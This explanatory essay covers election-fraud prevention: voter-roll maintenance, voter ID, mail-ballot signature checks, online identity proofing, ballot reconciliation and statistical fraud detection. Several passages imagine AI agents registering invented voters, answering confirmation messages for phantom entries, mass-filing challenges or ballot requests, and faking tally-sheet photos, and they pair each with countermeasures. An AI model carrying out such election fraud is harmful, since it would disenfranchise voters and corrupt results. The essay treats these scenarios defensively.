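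Some of these people then turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. The election commission restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data behind them. It listed most of the rest in separate poll books, so that anyone who still lived at the old address could sign and vote. ERIC forbids its members to release its lists, but the poll books were public, so Huber and colleagues could use them to measure the errors.

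Huber and colleagues estimated that about 4 percent of the people in these books voted in 2018 from the address they had supposedly left. The true error rate must be higher, since many people who hadn't moved didn't vote. Among those who did vote, about 9 percent were still at the old address, which the researchers consider a likely upper limit on the error rate. Some of the people wrongly listed as movers had registered a car at a holiday home or at their child's college. By the main estimate, 6.5 percent of minority registrants in the books voted from the supposedly outdated address, compared with 2.7 percent of white registrants. The researchers suspect that frequent moves explain the gap, because they make it hard to tell which address is the latest.

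About 27,000 registrants had apparently not moved, counting those who returned the card, those the commission restored and the roughly 9,000 who voted from the poll books. Fewer than a quarter of them had returned the card, so failing to return it is poor evidence of a move. A card that comes back as undeliverable is better evidence, and the researchers suggest treating the 83,743 registrants whose cards came back that way differently from the 251,959 who didn't answer. They still regard list maintenance as essential, because most of the people ERIC flagged had moved.

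### Brazil's voter audits

Brazil has tried the opposite approach, making everyone in a suspicious town register again. In *Voter Buying*, Hidalgo and Nichter (2015) studied these audits as a defense against politicians who pay outsiders to transfer their registration. These outsiders are living people with genuine documents. The national electoral court was already using its database to remove dead and duplicate voters, but this did not catch people who lied about where they lived. According to MIT News, Hidalgo thinks politicians import voters because they can no longer use cheaper ways to rig an election.

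The court's main condition for an audit is that a town's electorate exceeds 80 percent of its population. A town at 79 percent is much like one at 81 percent, so comparing towns just below and just above the threshold isolates the effect of the audit. Some towns above the threshold were not audited because two further conditions applied, and Hidalgo and Nichter adjusted for this.

The 2007 and 2008 audits cut registration by 12.5 percentage points of the population, or about 1,900 names in a typical town. Turnout fell by 6 points, which means votes had been cast under many of those names. A sitting mayor's chance of reelection dropped by 18 points, from a base of 53 percent. Mayors are well placed to import voters because they control public jobs and often lend staff to the offices that process registration transfers.

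A drop in registration could also mean that genuine residents failed to register again, as happened in Northern Ireland. The best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation is that the effects were larger in towns that had received many transfers and in towns whose neighbors had lost many voters. The method is still burdensome because 6.8 million people had to register again, though the trigger limited that burden to 5.4 percent of the national electorate.

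### Citizenship checks in the United States

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, is a federal database built to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and invited states to upload their entire voter rolls. A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law. The Supreme Court has revived it for now, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

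The government argues that states can't easily find ineligible voters without SAVE. It told the Court that since May 2025 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. Critics reply that many of the flags are wrong. Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that misuse of an error-prone tool could disenfranchise Americans. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reports that some state officials have also complained of faulty data. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, pointed to the risk for recently naturalized citizens, whom old records may still list as foreigners.

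*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that an analysis published in December 2026 found that 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. If that share applies to all 28,635, the system wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or one in 10,000 of the voters checked. Even that low error rate makes more than a fifth of the flags wrong, because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare. The other 22,300 or so people flagged amount to 0.03 percent of the voters checked.

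A flag of this quality justifies sending a letter and requesting documents, but not cancelling the registration. Federal law also bans systematic removals within 90 days of a federal election, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The administration and Republican state officials argue that the ban shouldn't cover noncitizens. The Supreme Court's majority noted that individual inquiries remain lawful in that period, and that blocking SAVE would have prevented them.

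### When outsiders automate removal

Outside groups also try to get names removed. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* describes one that pressed the state to act on a list of people suspected of having moved. The newspaper's analysis found that voters in non-white and low-income areas were more likely to be on the list, and that people there were also likely to be on it by mistake.

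Where the law lets private citizens challenge other people's registrations, software can turn a list of voters flagged as having moved into thousands of separate complaints. Even at Wisconsin's minimum error rate of 4 percent, 10,000 challenges would target 400 people who hadn't moved. An AI agent could word each complaint differently and attach a plausible reason. Because each complaint would name only one voter, it could also be harder to tell systematic from individual removal under the law. Election offices can require challengers to sign for each name and state what they personally know about that voter. A challenge based only on a database match should count as a tip, which the office handles through its usual notice and waiting period.

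Online cancellation forms help people who are moving away, but if a form asks only for personal facts, anyone who has bought those facts can cancel a stranger's registration. Sweeney and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker could submit false changes to voters' records, and a false cancellation would presumably cost about as much. Nobody has to appear in person to delete a real voter this way, unlike voting in a phantom's name at a polling place. An office can prevent most of the damage by mailing a notice before a cancellation takes effect and keeping the old entry so that a clerk can restore it if the voter turns up on election day.

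### Names that no record contradicts

Matching works because real people leave records when they die, move or register again. An invented person leaves no such records unless the inventor makes a mistake. List maintenance therefore catches outdated entries much better than newly invented ones. It helps against impostors who vote in the names of the dead, as Tammany's repeaters did, but it would catch few of the entries created by an AI agent that successfully registered a thousand invented people.

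Requests for confirmation could favor phantom entries over real voters. Fewer than 2 percent of Wisconsin's suspected movers returned a postcard confirming they still lived at the same address. If an office switched to email to get more replies, an AI agent would answer on time for every phantom it controlled while real voters kept ignoring the messages, so an online reply shouldn't count as proof that a voter exists.

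Officials can find invented people on the roll by checking that voters exist. They can compare the size of the roll with the population, as Brazil does, though this reveals only large frauds. They can also visit a random sample of addresses. Brazil's state courts may order an audit after visiting 5 percent of a town's voters at home and finding serious irregularities. A much smaller sample can reveal a problem. If 1 percent of the names on a roll were invented, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were invented, officials would need to visit about 3,000 voters to have the same chance of finding one. Some real voters will be out when officials call, so officials should visit a second time before questioning a registration.

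## Checking that the person voting is the person on the roll

Even an accurate roll doesn't stop someone from giving a real voter's name at a polling place. Until 2023, voters in Great Britain only had to confirm their name and address, as Stanford (2024) explains in *The Past, Present and Future of Voter ID in Great Britain*. Most places require identification. In Tom Barton's dataset of 246 electoral jurisdictions, which Stanford cites, 70.7 percent require photo identification and another 12.9 percent require a document without a photo.

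### What each check stops

| Check | What it stops | Cost to real voters | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll worker knows the voter | Strangers using local names | Newcomers may meet suspicion | A voter arrives and finds their name already crossed off |
| Signature | Impostors who can't imitate the voter's hand | Trouble for people whose handwriting has changed | Poll book and registration file disagree, if anyone compares them |
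| Photo identification | Impostors without a suitable document | People without a document can't vote | Clerks can count the voters they refuse, but not the impostors they accept |
| Indelible ink | Second votes by the same person | A stained finger, which reveals who voted | Ink washes off, or names are crossed off for people with clean fingers |
| Fingerprint or face scan | People whose bodies don't match the record | Queues, and refusals when the scanner misreads someone | Staff at some polling places bypass the machine unusually often |

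Ink is the only one of these checks that works without any record of the voter. An impostor can still vote once, but Turner estimated that a New York repeater could cast five to ten votes at a general election, so ink that didn't wash off would have cut a repeater's votes by at least 80 percent. Recognition by a poll worker puts no burden on settled residents, but it works less well as a town grows and fails when the workers take part in the fraud.

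Where voters must show photo identification, an impostor needs a document with the voter's name and a photo that resembles the impostor. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Voter ID* (2026), from a group that wants Britain to drop the requirement, cites expert evidence that passport checks go wrong 20 to 35 percent of the time, and 75 percent when the photo shows a much younger person, but it doesn't separate accepting an impostor from refusing a real voter. In 2024, British clerks turned away only one voter in 400 over identification, even temporarily, so they can't be refusing real voters often, and most of their errors must favor impostors. Even if clerks missed three impostors in four, someone who tried to impersonate ten voters would need ten documents and would have a 94 percent chance of being stopped at least once.

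Fingerprint and face scans tie a vote to the voter's body, which can change over time. DiResta notes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that manual labor can wear fingerprints away and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. Failed checks in India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. An election office that uses scanners therefore needs another way to admit voters the scanners reject. A dishonest official could use that route to let impostors in, so staff should record every use of it and compare the records across polling places afterwards.

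### How often impersonation happens

British police record very few allegations of impersonation at polling stations. The Electoral Reform Society gives the figure for 2019, and Kieran (2026), who campaigns for looser identification rules, gives those for later years in *No, Burnham isn't scrapping voter ID*.

| Year | Photo identification in Great Britain | Allegations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
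| 2019 | In some pilot areas | 33 | One conviction, one caution |
| 2022 | No | 7 | No convictions |
| 2023 | From May, in most English elections | 2 | No convictions |
| 2024 | Yes, with exceptions in Scotland and Wales | 7 | No convictions |

The 2019 total is one allegation for every 1.8 million votes. Supporters of the new rule can cite the fall in allegations between the two general election years, 2019 and 2024, and between the two years without one. But 2019 had an unusually large number of votes, and the counts are so small that a few complaints in one town could change these comparisons. A government evaluation of the first year called the evidence on impersonation "inconclusive".

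Better registers may also have helped reduce impersonation. In Parallel Parliament's *Elections Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), an election official told members of Parliament that impersonation at the polls had declined before the new law. The official credited checks at polling stations and careful work on the register, including removing duplicates and visiting addresses with many registered voters.

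In the United States, Justin Levitt of Loyola Law School looked for impersonation in elections from 2000 to 2014. Project Vote's *Debunking In Person Voter Fraud* (2017) reports that he found 31 credible incidents among more than a billion ballots, or about one in 32 million, some of which may have been clerical errors. The Hill's *On the Trail* reports that investigators found four cases of fraud among 135 million ballots in 2016.

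These counts include only the cases that someone noticed. Convictions capture even fewer, because the police have to find a person who gave someone else's name and then left. The Somerset Leveller, a local newspaper, reports that 1,386 allegations of electoral fraud of all kinds in Britain between 2018 and 2022 led to 11 convictions and six cautions. Allegations can also overstate fraud, since a clerk who crosses off the wrong name can make it look as if someone impersonated that voter. Wisconsin's clerks referred 127 possible frauds or irregularities over two recent elections, but WisPolitics reports that the state doesn't know how many led to charges. One district attorney said the referrals often contained too little information to pursue.

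Large-scale impersonation of real voters would probably be hard to hide. Suppose that 60 percent of the people on the roll vote, and an impostor picks names at random. Each false vote then has a 60 percent chance of being in the name of someone who has already voted or who will turn up later and complain. The chance that ten false votes all avoid such names is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. Some complaints would go unrecorded, but a fraud of several thousand votes would still be very noticeable.

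The argument doesn't cover an impostor who votes in names that nobody will turn up to complain about, such as those of a phantom voter or someone who has moved abroad. To catch these votes, officials have to search the records, as Wu and colleagues did in Washington State when they looked for votes by the dead. If only one impersonation in a thousand came to light, Levitt's 31 cases would represent 31,000, which is still one ballot in 32,000. That would be too few to matter in most elections, but enough to decide a close local race if one campaign had organized them.

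### British voters without identification

Estimates of how many British voters the photo requirement stops differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they count different people.

| Election | Who counted | Whom they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Polling station staff | Voters refused who never came back | At least 0.25% |
| July 2024 | Polling station staff | Voters refused who never came back | 0.08% |
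| July 2024 | Survey researchers | Electors refused, or who stayed away for lack of identification | About 1.3% |
| May 2025 | Staff in 44 English councils | Voters who could not get a ballot | 0.1% |
| May 2026 | Observers in England | Voters turned away, including any who returned later | 2.07% |

The first figure represents about 14,000 people, according to BBC News' *ID rules stopped 14,000 people voting, watchdog finds*. Full Fact's *Were 99.75% of people able to cast their vote* explains that this is an underestimate, partly because staff reminded some voters about identification before they reached the desk where refusals were counted. The Electoral Commission put the 2024 total at about 16,000, excluding the two thirds of people refused who came back with a document. The Commission could report on only 44 councils for 2025 because councils no longer have to collect the data, which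 makes it hard to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

Staff can't count people who stay home. The University of Manchester's *Almost 2 million people didn't have the right ID to vote* uses surveys to estimate that the identification rule kept more than half a million people from voting in 2024, most of whom never tried to vote. Surveys may overstate this number, because some people may give identification as a respectable excuse for not voting. When the Electoral Commission asked nonvoters for their reason, 4 percent mentioned identification unprompted, but 10 percent chose it from a list. The true number is therefore probably well above 16,000, but may be below half a million.

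Democracy Volunteers' *Continuing Voter ID challenges in 2026 elections* reports that observers watched 13,179 people try to vote in England in May 2026 and saw staff turn away 273, or 2.07 percent. The rate was 1.29 percent in 2024 and 1.97 percent in 2025. Of the people turned away in 2026, 98 had come with somebody else. If those companions were registered and had identification, letting one voter vouch for another could have helped more than a third of the people refused.

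The burden falls unevenly, as nonvoters in lower social grades were more likely than others to blame a lack of identification. The government offers a free voting document to anyone who needs one, but the Electoral Commission says voters used only about 26,000 in July 2024. The Electoral Reform Society gives a higher figure of 72,497, which is still about a tenth of the estimated 750,000 voters who need one.

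### The dispute over identification laws

Supporters of identification laws argue that a state shouldn't wait for proof of a fraud that is hard to detect. *Democracy in Danger* (von Spakovsky, 2008) cites American elections overturned because of fraud, including a 2003 mayoral race in East Chicago, Indiana. In 2008, the US Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo identification law and observed that fraud could affect a close election. Support extends beyond conservatives. A commission led by former President Jimmy Carter and former Secretary of State James Baker said that elections need safeguards to confirm who is voting. WiredGov's *Electoral fraud* notes that the British Electoral Commission recommended identification at polling stations.

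The main weakness in this case is that many of the frauds its supporters cite happened elsewhere in the process. One of von Spakovsky's case studies is the theft of local elections in Greene County, Alabama, through absentee ballots. *More Voter Fraud Exposed* (von Spakovsky and Hodge, 2025), a newer collection, opens with a woman who voted in two states, a mayor who refused to count ballots and a candidate who forged requests for absentee ballots. Checking voters' faces against their photo ID at a polling place would not have prevented any of these.

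Opponents of voter identification laws argue that they exclude many real voters to prevent very few false votes, and that the people excluded are disproportionately poor or from minorities. American research on turnout is divided. Stanford cites studies by Hajnal and colleagues (2018) and Kuk and colleagues (2020) on the disproportionate effect on ethnic minorities, but also Cantoni and Pons (2021), who questioned whether the laws reduce minority turnout. A law can stop some people from voting without visibly changing turnout, because few regular voters lack identification and campaigns may help those who do.

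Whether Britain's photo requirement prevents more false votes than real ones depends on how much impersonation goes undetected. If it prevents 16,000 real votes at a general election, it would have to stop nearly 500 impersonations for each of the 33 reported in 2019 to prevent as many false votes. That is conceivable but unlikely. If it prevents half a million real votes, it would have to stop about 15,000 for each one reported, which isn't plausible. Supporters can reply that a false vote may do more damage to the result than a lost one, because organized false votes all go to one candidate while lost votes are spread among many. But the lost votes aren't spread evenly.

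Both sides also appeal to public trust. Stanford reports that in areas that tested identification in 2018, the share of people who saw electoral fraud as a problem fell from 19 to 9 percent, while opinion elsewhere stayed stable. The national rule has had no such visible effect. In both 2022, before it applied, and 2024, 87 percent of the public thought voting at polling stations was safe from fraud. *Voter ID Has Damaged Trust in UK Elections, Study Finds* (Mortimer, 2026) describes 1,000 interviews by academics at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 13 percent of people said the rule had increased their trust and 35 percent said it had reduced it. The steady 87 percent is better evidence, because people asked how a rule changed their trust may answer with their opinion of the rule.

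The design of an ID law matters more than the principle of requiring ID. In the 2018 tests, Swindon let voters show the card that the council mails to every registered voter, and 95 percent of them did. Swindon also allowed vouching. Only 0.06 percent of its voters failed to return with acceptable proof, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 percent in the other four areas. A mailed card has no photo, but like a mailed registration code, it is hard to collect in bulk.

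The British government proposes to keep the voter identification requirement but accept more kinds of identification, according to Full Fact's *Government not removing need to show ID to vote in some elections* (2026). The main addition is a bank card in the voter's name. Kieran cites government research that this would cut the share of people without accepted identification from 2–4 percent to under 1 percent. The Electoral Commission considers a card without a photo less secure, and a witness from Northern Ireland told members of Parliament that he would rather add more photo documents there (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Because there are so few known impersonations, accepting bank cards seems worth the added security risk. Vouching would help people who still lack accepted identification, and the signed statement would give investigators the name of the person who vouched.

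### Ballots that arrive by mail

With a mail ballot, the impostor never has to appear in person. The official who told Parliament that impersonation at polling stations had declined said the real concern was postal voting, particularly people who collect ballots from voters' homes. In one of von Spakovsky and Hodge's cases, a candidate for mayor forged more than 100 requests for absentee ballots and gave a fake nursing home as the delivery address.

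Many American election offices compare the signature on a mail ballot's return envelope with one on file. When forgery is rare, even an accurate check flags mostly genuine signatures. As a hypothetical example, suppose an office receives a million mail ballots, 100 of them forged, and its clerks catch 80 percent of forgeries while wrongly questioning 1 percent of genuine signatures. They would flag 80 forgeries and about 10,000 genuine signatures.

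| | Ballots | Signatures questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 100 | 80 |
| Genuine | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only one questioned ballot in 126 would be a forgery. Even if the clerks wrongly questioned a tenth as many genuine signatures, the office would still question about 12 real voters for every forger. Throwing out these ballots would do far more harm than the fraud. An office should instead contact each voter, using contact details it already holds rather than any on the envelope, and allow time for the voter to confirm the ballot.

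A signature check also can't expose someone who signed both the registration and the ballot, as the Californian who registered her dog did. A relative who has practiced the voter's signature for years may pass too. Software can help a forger who has a picture of the real signature, which is another reason to keep signatures out of public records. But someone still has to get hold of a genuine ballot and envelope for each forged vote. AI agents pose more of a threat when ballots are requested, because they could file thousands of requests. As with registration, officials can guard against this by sending a notice to the registered address and searching for delivery addresses that many requests share.

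### Proving identity through a screen

A clerk at a polling place can hold the document and look at the person, but a clerk working online sees only what the applicant's computer sends, and an attacker controls that computer. DiResta writes that AI can now produce identity documents realistic enough to pass checks that rely on uploaded pictures, and that filters let people look and sound like someone else on a live call. An employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video meeting with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of his finance chief and several colleagues. An election clerk who has never met the applicant would be even less likely to notice a deepfake.

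DiResta gives no failure rates for these checks, and she helped write a proposal for personhood credentials, which would replace many of them. Some verification companies now ask applicants to turn their heads on camera, which may still stop careless attackers. But an attacker who gets past an automated check can use the same method for the next thousand names, while someone who takes a borrowed passport to a polling station gets one vote. An uploaded document, a selfie or a voice on the phone is no longer enough to justify issuing a ballot.

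Estonia lets citizens vote online in national elections and identifies them by a secret key rather than by appearance. The state issues each citizen a digital identity, with the key stored on a chip and protected by codes. The voter's device uses the key to sign the ballot, and the election system checks the signature mathematically. A convincing fake face is useless to an attacker without the key, but a flaw in the chip or the cryptography could affect many voters at once.

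The signature proves that someone used the right key and codes, but not that this person was the owner or that the owner chose freely. A relative or an AI agent with access to both could vote in the owner's place. Estonians can vote online more than once, and only the last vote counts, so a person who voted under pressure can change the vote later in private. This doesn't help someone who never learns that somebody else has voted in their name.

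### Party contests

Elections for party leader can decide who governs a country, yet parties often check their voters less strictly than the state does. A party that lets people join and vote online is effectively inviting anyone to take part. Checking members against the electoral register may not help, since some parties admit people who are too young to vote in public elections or aren't citizens.

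A membership fee makes bulk fraud more expensive. At $25 each, 10,000 false members would cost an attacker $250,000, compared with almost nothing if registration were free. But a fee proves only that somebody paid. Organizations that exist entirely online already have this problem. DiResta describes people who tried to control several digital wallets to gain more influence over votes in groups that govern cryptocurrencies.

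A party can protect itself by closing its membership list before the contest and checking each member's identity before issuing a ballot, either in person or with a code mailed to a home address. It should then publish how many people registered, how many passed the check and how many voted. A large drop between the first two numbers could mean the party kept out thousands of fakes, or that thousands of real supporters gave up, as some voters did in Northern Ireland when registration became stricter. A contact audit, in which staff ask a random sample of the people named in the registrations whether they took part, would help tell the two apart. The sample has to include people who never finished the check, and staff should reach them by phone or mail, since an emailed reply proves little.

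## Making the number of ballots match the number of voters

Identity checks don't stop ballot-stuffing, because the extra ballots are added without anyone checking in. The defense is reconciliation, or checking that the number of ballots equals the number of people recorded as voting. This works only if officials record the numbers at several points in the day and let outsiders see them.

### One polling place

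Before the vote, the election office prints official ballots and records how many it sends to each polling place. On the morning of the vote, officers show witnesses from rival parties that the box is empty, then seal it. Whenever an officer hands out a ballot, a clerk marks the voter's name in the poll book. After the polls close, the officers count the unused ballots and the marks in the poll book before they open the box, because anyone who knew how many ballots it held could adjust those counts to match. They count the votes in front of the witnesses and post the result outside. The election office later publishes the result for each polling place and recounts the paper ballots from a random sample of polling places.

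Suppose a polling place receives 800 ballots. At the end of the day, 212 are unused, and voters have spoiled 6 and exchanged them for new ones. The box should therefore contain 582 ballots, and the clerk has marked 582 names. If the officers find 622 ballots in the box, there are 40 too many, and they can use the other numbers to help work out where the extra ballots came from.

| | Honest vote | Extra ballots from outside | Extra ballots from the unused pile | Same, with false marks in the poll book |
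|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Unused | 212 | 212 | 172 | 172 |
| Spoiled | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Should be in the box | 582 | 582 | 622 | 622 |
| Names marked | 582 | 582 | 582 | 622 |
| Found in the box | 582 | 622 | 622 | 622 |

If 212 ballots are still unused, the 40 extra ballots in the box are forgeries or came from another polling place. If only 172 are left, someone stuffed the box with official ballots or the clerk forgot to mark off 40 voters. A busy clerk may miss one or two voters, but is very unlikely to miss 40. If the false ballots look like the others, nobody can pick them out, so officials have to compare the excess with the winner's margin, and a court may have to decide whether the result stands.

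Corrupt officers can make the number of ballots match the number of voters by marking people who stayed home as having voted. Auditors can expose this with a contact audit, in which they ask a random sample of the people marked as voting whether they did. If 40 of 622 people marked as voting had stayed home, a random sample of 50 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Reconciliation also misses swapped ballots. Replacing 40 ballots for one candidate with 40 for a rival changes the lead by 80 votes but leaves the number of ballots the same. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) looks for swaps in the order in which officers counted the ballots at a Russian election. The votes came out in random order at one polling place, but at another, three packs of identical ballots for the same five pro-government candidates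 interrupted the sequence, and the study describes an alleged swap of a bag containing 129 ballots. Even if 30 percent of voters had chosen those five candidates, the chance of any given 20 ballots in a row all being for them is about one in 29 billion. The study also calls the seals used at elections unreliable, so witnesses have good reason to stay with the box throughout voting.

### Party tickets and the official ballot

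For much of the nineteenth century, American officials couldn't compare the number of ballots used with the number supplied, because the parties printed the ballots and could make as many as they liked. American Heritage's *The Magic Ballot* (2024) describes the tiny tissue-paper ballots of South Carolina's Democrats in 1880, which a nimble voter could slip into the box several at a time. Boston and California favored large ballots, which were harder to stuff but let onlookers see how each man voted. Distinctive ballots also let vote buyers check that the men they paid had voted as agreed.

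The solution came from Australia, where the government printed one ballot listing every party's candidates. Louisville, Kentucky, introduced this system to the United States in 1888, and Massachusetts then adopted it statewide. A vote-buying scandal in that year's presidential election spread the idea. By 1892, 38 states had official ballots, and by 1910 only Georgia and South Carolina did not.

The reform gave officials a known supply of ballots and gave voters secrecy, but it also made voting harder for people who couldn't read. Campbell cites historian J. Morgan Kousser, who argues that states used the secret ballot mainly to exclude illiterate citizens, who were disproportionately Black or immigrants. Louisville's first official ballot didn't show candidates' parties. An 1892 law grouped candidates into party columns, which made the ballot easier to use for people who couldn't read the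 names.

Reconciliation can also reveal votes that nobody counted. In 1864, Ohio recorded huge majorities for Abraham Lincoln among soldiers from the Democratic south of the state. American Heritage reports that 80 years later a historian found these soldiers' ballots in an archive, still sealed in their envelopes. Comparing the number of reported votes with the number of opened envelopes would have revealed the fraud.

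### Louisville in 1905

Louisville's Democratic machine, led by John Whallen, stole a municipal election seventeen years after the city introduced the official ballot. Campbell finds that even vote buying continued there, which disputes the long-held view that the secret ballot cleaned up American elections. Charles Seymour and Donald Frary, for example, wrote in 1918 that fraud had become uncommon since the secret ballot's introduction, and the historian Richard Jensen held that the Midwest had entered "an era of honesty" apart from isolated pockets of corruption.

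The ballot law failed in Louisville because the police and officials who should have enforced it took part in the fraud. Even Arthur Wallace, who had written the law, supported Whallen. In 1930, Wallace and a police lieutenant who had been involved in the fraud were honorary pallbearers at the funeral of Whallen's brother.

Much of the fraud consisted of keeping opponents from voting. Unlike other southern states, Kentucky had not disfranchised Black citizens by law. Campbell argues that this made the machine especially willing to use illegal means on election day to stop them, along with well-to-do Republicans, from voting. Reconciliation can't detect this, because a person driven away from the polls leaves neither a ballot nor a mark in the poll book. When the case reached Kentucky's Court of Appeals in 1907, one judge calculated that the defeated candidates would have won by between 3,425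 and 5,332 votes if everyone shut out had supported them.

The evidence comes largely from a lawsuit, and Campbell quotes a warning that lawyers on each side of such cases cared more about winning than finding the facts. He therefore compared the testimony with police records and newspapers of different political loyalties. That makes his account fairly convincing for Louisville, though we can't tell from one city how common such fraud was elsewhere.

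### Photographs of the tally in Afghanistan

An honest count at the polling place achieves little if someone changes the numbers on the way to the capital. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, measured this kind of fraud in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Officers counted the ballots at each polling center, posted the results outside, and sent copies of the results forms to a provincial office, which passed them on to Kabul. Because the ballots stayed in local storage, someone could change the reported result just by altering a form.

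The researchers' staff photographed the posted forms the morning after the vote and compared them with the totals the election commission later published. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed at 78 percent of the 346 polling stations with both sets of numbers. In one case, the photograph showed votes for several candidates, while the supposed carbon copy in Kabul showed none and named a different polling center manager.

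Some differences may have innocent causes, such as officials correcting mistakes or canceling suspicious votes. But on average the changes favored powerful candidates, which honest corrections shouldn't do. That finding depends on leaving out a few extreme cases, so the evidence that totals changed is stronger than the evidence about who gained.

Callen and Long also tested whether a warning would deter fraud. On election day they delivered letters to 238 of 471 polling centers, chosen at random. The letters told the managers that someone would photograph the results the next day. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 18.9 percent of the centers without a letter and 8.1 percent of those with one. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell by about a quarter, from roughly 21 to 15 per polling station.

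The letters also seem to have reduced fraud nearby, whereas the observers in Ghana pushed some of it to neighboring centers. Powerful candidates received about seven fewer votes at stations within a kilometer of a center that got a letter. Perhaps managers warned one another, or feared that someone would photograph their forms too. The study covered only relatively safe centers in provincial capitals, so the letters might have worked less well in areas the government barely controlled.

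A photograph of a tally sheet is useful only if people trust it, and AI can now produce a convincing picture of one that never existed. Election offices can make fakes easier to detect by giving each party's witness a signed copy of the tally sheet and publishing a scan of the original. If a disputed photograph appears online, anyone can then compare it with the scan and the copies held by rival parties' witnesses.

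If the forms are in doubt, officials can inspect the ballots. In Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election, Hamid Karzai first appeared to have won 53 percent of the vote. Investigators inspected a random sample of ballots and reduced his share to 47 percent, short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round.

### Observers in Moscow

FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* describes how Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues measured fraud in Moscow during the December 2011 parliamentary election. A Russian civic group trained more than 500 volunteer observers. The researchers selected every 25th polling station in each district, and the group had enough observers for 156 of the 185 selected. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the organizers kept the choice of stations secret until the last possible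 moment, even from the observers, so that officials could not prepare.

At the stations with observers, the ruling party, United Russia, won a vote share 10.8 percentage points lower than elsewhere, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. The drop in turnout suggests that many of the false votes were extra ballots rather than miscounted ones. The researchers estimated that fraud gave the party at least 635,000 votes in the city.

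That estimate is a minimum because observers didn't stop all the fraud. They reported serious violations at 43 stations, and at another 38 they couldn't get an official copy of the result because officials had expelled the observers or the head of the station refused to provide one. Using only the 75 stations where observers saw nothing serious raises the estimate to 1.09 million votes. This figure may well be closer to the truth, but it is less rigorous, since some of those stations may have been honest to begin with.

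In *Election observer effects*, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) describe a similar experiment at the same election, in which they randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects. Both results can be right, since Enikolopov and colleagues don't claim that their estimate applies outside Moscow. Observers can reduce only the fraud that happens in front of them, and cities may differ in how much of their fraud happens where observers can see it.

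In St. Petersburg, much of the fraud apparently happened after polling stations had signed their results. FREE Policy Briefs reports that signed copies from 269 polling stations gave Vladimir Putin about 50 percent of the vote in the March 2012 presidential election, while the official figure was 65 percent. Similar allegations followed the September 2026 parliamentary election. In Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026), Shukshin points to a polling station where the original tally gave United Russia 21.5 percent, and says that an election commission member had to "fight" to obtain the sheet. An observer who leaves without a signed copy can describe what happened in the room but can't prove that someone changed the result afterwards.

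### What turnout can reveal

If nobody kept copies, analysts can still look for signs of stuffing in the published results. Suppose 500 of a polling place's 1,000 registered voters vote, and 200 of them choose the governing party. If someone adds 200 ballots for that party, turnout rises from 50 to 70 percent and the party's share from 40 to 57 percent. When this happens at many polling places, the party appears to do best where turnout is highest.

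Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, built a test on this pattern. Their model assumes that honest turnout and honest support vary around typical values, and that a certain fraction of places then commit fraud. At a place with moderate fraud, the winner's total is:

votes = N × [a × v + x × (1 − a) + x^α × (1 − v) × a]

Here N is the number of registered voters, a is the honest turnout, v is the winner's honest share and x is the intensity of the fraud. The first term is the winner's honest votes, the second is the ballots added for people who stayed home, and the third is the votes taken from opponents. A larger α means the fraud consists more of adding ballots and less of miscounting them. With 1,000 voters, a turnout of 50 percent, an honest share of 40 percent, x = 0.2 and α = 2, the winner gets 200 honest votes, 100 added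 ballots and 12 votes taken from opponents.

The model also includes extreme fraud, in which a place reports nearly full turnout and nearly every vote for the winner. A computer tries different fractions of places with moderate and extreme fraud and keeps the combination that best matches the real results.

| Election | Places with moderate fraud, best fit | Places with extreme fraud, best fit |
|---|---|---|
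| Russia 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

Both fractions were also zero or close to it in the other countries the main analysis covered, including Austria, France and Spain.

A good fit doesn't prove fraud, because real differences between voters can produce odd patterns too. In Canada, the Conservatives did much worse in Quebec than in most other provinces, which split the results into two clusters. In Finland, an energetic campaign by one party seems to have affected both turnout and votes. Klimek and colleagues conclude only that fraud in Russia and Uganda "can not be ruled out" as an explanation for the moderate pattern. However, they find it hard to explain thousands of places with full turnout and unanimous votes by anything other than fraud. *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* reduces the problem by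 comparing each polling station with others in the same district, so differences between cities and villages matter less.

In Moscow in December 2011, United Russia did better at polling stations with higher turnout. FREE Policy Briefs reports that this link disappeared in the presidential election three months later, after mass protests and with tens of thousands of observers across the country. The city's population had hardly changed, so lasting differences between neighborhoods can't easily explain the earlier pattern.

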